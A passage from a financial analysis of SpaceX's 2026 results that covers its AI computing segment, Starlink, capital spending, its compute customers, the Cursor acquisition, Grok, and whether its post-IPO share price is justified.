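| Space revenue | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Connectivity revenue | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| AI revenue | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Total revenue | 4.7 | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| Total operating profit or loss | −1.9 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| AI capital spending | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
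| Total capital spending | 10.1 | 18.4 | 19.6 |

AI revenue rose ninefold in two quarters and overtook Starlink's. The AI segment, which SpaceX has renamed Super Intelligence, cut its operating loss from $2.5 billion in the first quarter to $1.3 billion in the second. In the third quarter, connectivity earned $2.4 billion of the company's $2.8 billion operating profit, so rockets and AI together earned about $0.4 billion. If the rocket business was still losing money, the AI segment must have earned more than that.

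SpaceX's net income of $4.4 billion was higher than its operating profit, so a good part of it came from outside the ordinary business. Operating profit is therefore the better measure of how the company was doing.

Starlink also did well in the third quarter, though it added 1.6 million consumer subscribers when analysts had expected 2.3 million. Connectivity revenue was 69% higher than a year earlier, and operating profit nearly doubled. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX revenue surges to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* that Starlink's sales to businesses and governments had more than doubled to $1.8 billion in the second quarter, so the business was becoming less dependent on households.

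Starship made progress too. Musk said in August that the next flight would carry Starlink's new V3 satellites to their working orbit. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) includes a picture of the rocket taken from a V3 satellite the rocket had just released, which suggests that SpaceX met its target of a first payload in the second half of the year. Musk also moved the planned launch of the first computing satellites from 2028 to 2027. PitchBook found that SpaceX met only 17% of its past commitments on time, which is a good reason to wait for that launch.

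### Spending that outran the forecasts

The shares fell more than 8% in late trading after the August results, even though revenue and earnings beat forecasts, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Melissa Otto, head of research at the data provider Visible Alpha, told Fortune (2026) that the price dropped because AI capital spending was more than twice what analysts had expected. Analysts raised their earnings and spending forecasts after the results, according to Patra and Kapadia's *SpaceX postQ* (2026).

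Johnsen told analysts in August to expect about the same capital spending in each of the next two quarters. He was right about the third quarter, but on October 20 he said that fourth-quarter spending would be $35 billion to $40 billion, roughly double that of the third. The total for 2026 would then be $83 billion to $88 billion, about as much as SpaceX's IPO proceeds. At the first-quarter rate of spending, those proceeds would have lasted two years.

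Johnsen defended the spending by saying that new computing equipment pays for itself in less than a year. This is plausible for the Google contract, because Google's full fee comes to about $100,000 a year per chip, and a chip with its share of the data center could cost less than that. The segment's accounts do not yet show that equipment pays for itself this quickly. SpaceX spent $40 billion on AI equipment and buildings in nine months, while third-quarter AI revenue was running at $30 billion a year before costs. Some of that equipment was not yet in use, so the comparison is a little unfair to Johnsen.

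### Whether the compute customers stayed

Anthropic and Google were still customers when SpaceX reported its third-quarter results. Anthropic had been able to give 90 days' notice since about August, but Google cannot do so before the end of December.

In August Johnsen announced further SpaceX contracts worth $6.7 billion over six months, starting in October. Together with payments from Anthropic and Google at their full rates, these would bring in about $9.9 billion a quarter, more than the AI segment earned in the third quarter. According to Carter, Johnsen now expects total revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion in the first quarter of 2027.

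Johnsen probably would not have made this forecast if he expected to lose his largest customers soon. But a customer that gave notice in early December would keep paying until March, so the forecast is weak evidence that they will stay for the rest of 2027. The forecast also depends on much more than these contracts. If rockets and Starlink bring in the same $7 billion as in the third quarter, SpaceX needs another $18 billion from newer contracts, growth at Starlink, and its own AI products.

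Craig Moffett, an analyst who had been neutral on the shares at the IPO, argued that SpaceX's data centers need customers outside the technology industry. SpaceX's filing does not give its revenue from such customers, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Its current customers are AI companies, and investors were starting to question those companies' revenue. If they cut back together, SpaceX would have to fill a lot of empty capacity while everyone else who rents out chips was trying to do the same.

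### Cursor and Grok

SpaceX completed its $60 billion all-stock purchase of Cursor between the August and October results. By December it had about 440 million more shares than after the IPO, close to what $60 billion would buy at $135 a share. Existing holders' stakes are therefore about 3% smaller than in June.

In return SpaceX got an established product for programmers, which Grok had lacked, and a way into the business software market that made up most of its $28.5 trillion estimate. By early December it had renamed the tool Grok Build (DevOps.com, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*, December 2026).

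Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in August that customers' use of Grok had tripled after the July release of Grok 4.5, but she gave no starting figure. On November 10, Musk said that the upcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (November 2026). Musk had a strong incentive to claim the opposite, so his admission is better evidence than most of what companies publish about their own models.

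Musk predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. In August he had expected to release Grok 5 by the end of the year. Even if he is right, Anthropic will have had until January or February to improve its models, partly on chips it rents from SpaceX. Musk also told analysts that training Grok would eventually take only about 10% of SpaceX's computing power. The AI business that investors now own mainly rents out computing power, as Jim Chanos had complained before the IPO, though it does much more of this business than skeptics had forecast.

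### What the share price can settle

SpaceX's market value of about $1.8 trillion in December 2026 is much better evidence of what investors will pay than the $800 billion valuation was a year earlier. The main weakness of the December 2025 sale that valuation came from was its small size. Investors now trade about 94 million shares on an average day, three times the split-adjusted maximum in that sale, and anyone who thinks the price is too high can bet against it.

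The December buyers' 57% gain does not show that $800 billion was the right valuation at the time. They bought into a rocket and Starlink business, but SpaceX has since bought xAI and Cursor and signed contracts that nobody had announced in December. Some of the gain may also have come from public investors' willingness to pay more than private ones.

Whether the IPO price looks right depends heavily on the day. On June 16 the banks seemed to have priced the shares far too low, and six weeks later far too high, though the business changed much less than that in between. On December 4 the share price was slightly below $135, while an investor who wanted a return of 10% a year would have needed about $141 by then.

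SpaceX's results since June are a better test of the valuation than its share price. For IPO buyers to earn 10% a year, revenue had to grow by about 44% a year until 2035. If revenue reaches $140 billion in 2027, as Johnsen's first-quarter forecast implies, it needs to grow by only 23% a year after that. This still assumes a 25% profit margin and no new shares, but SpaceX's third-quarter operating margin was 19% before tax, and it has already issued shares for Cursor.

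SpaceX's revenue has grown much faster than most investors expected, yet its share price is roughly what it was in June. Investors may doubt that the computing contracts will last, or think the extra revenue costs too much to produce. The fall in AI stocks could also have hidden an improvement in SpaceX's prospects. The share price alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but contract renewals in 2027 should help.
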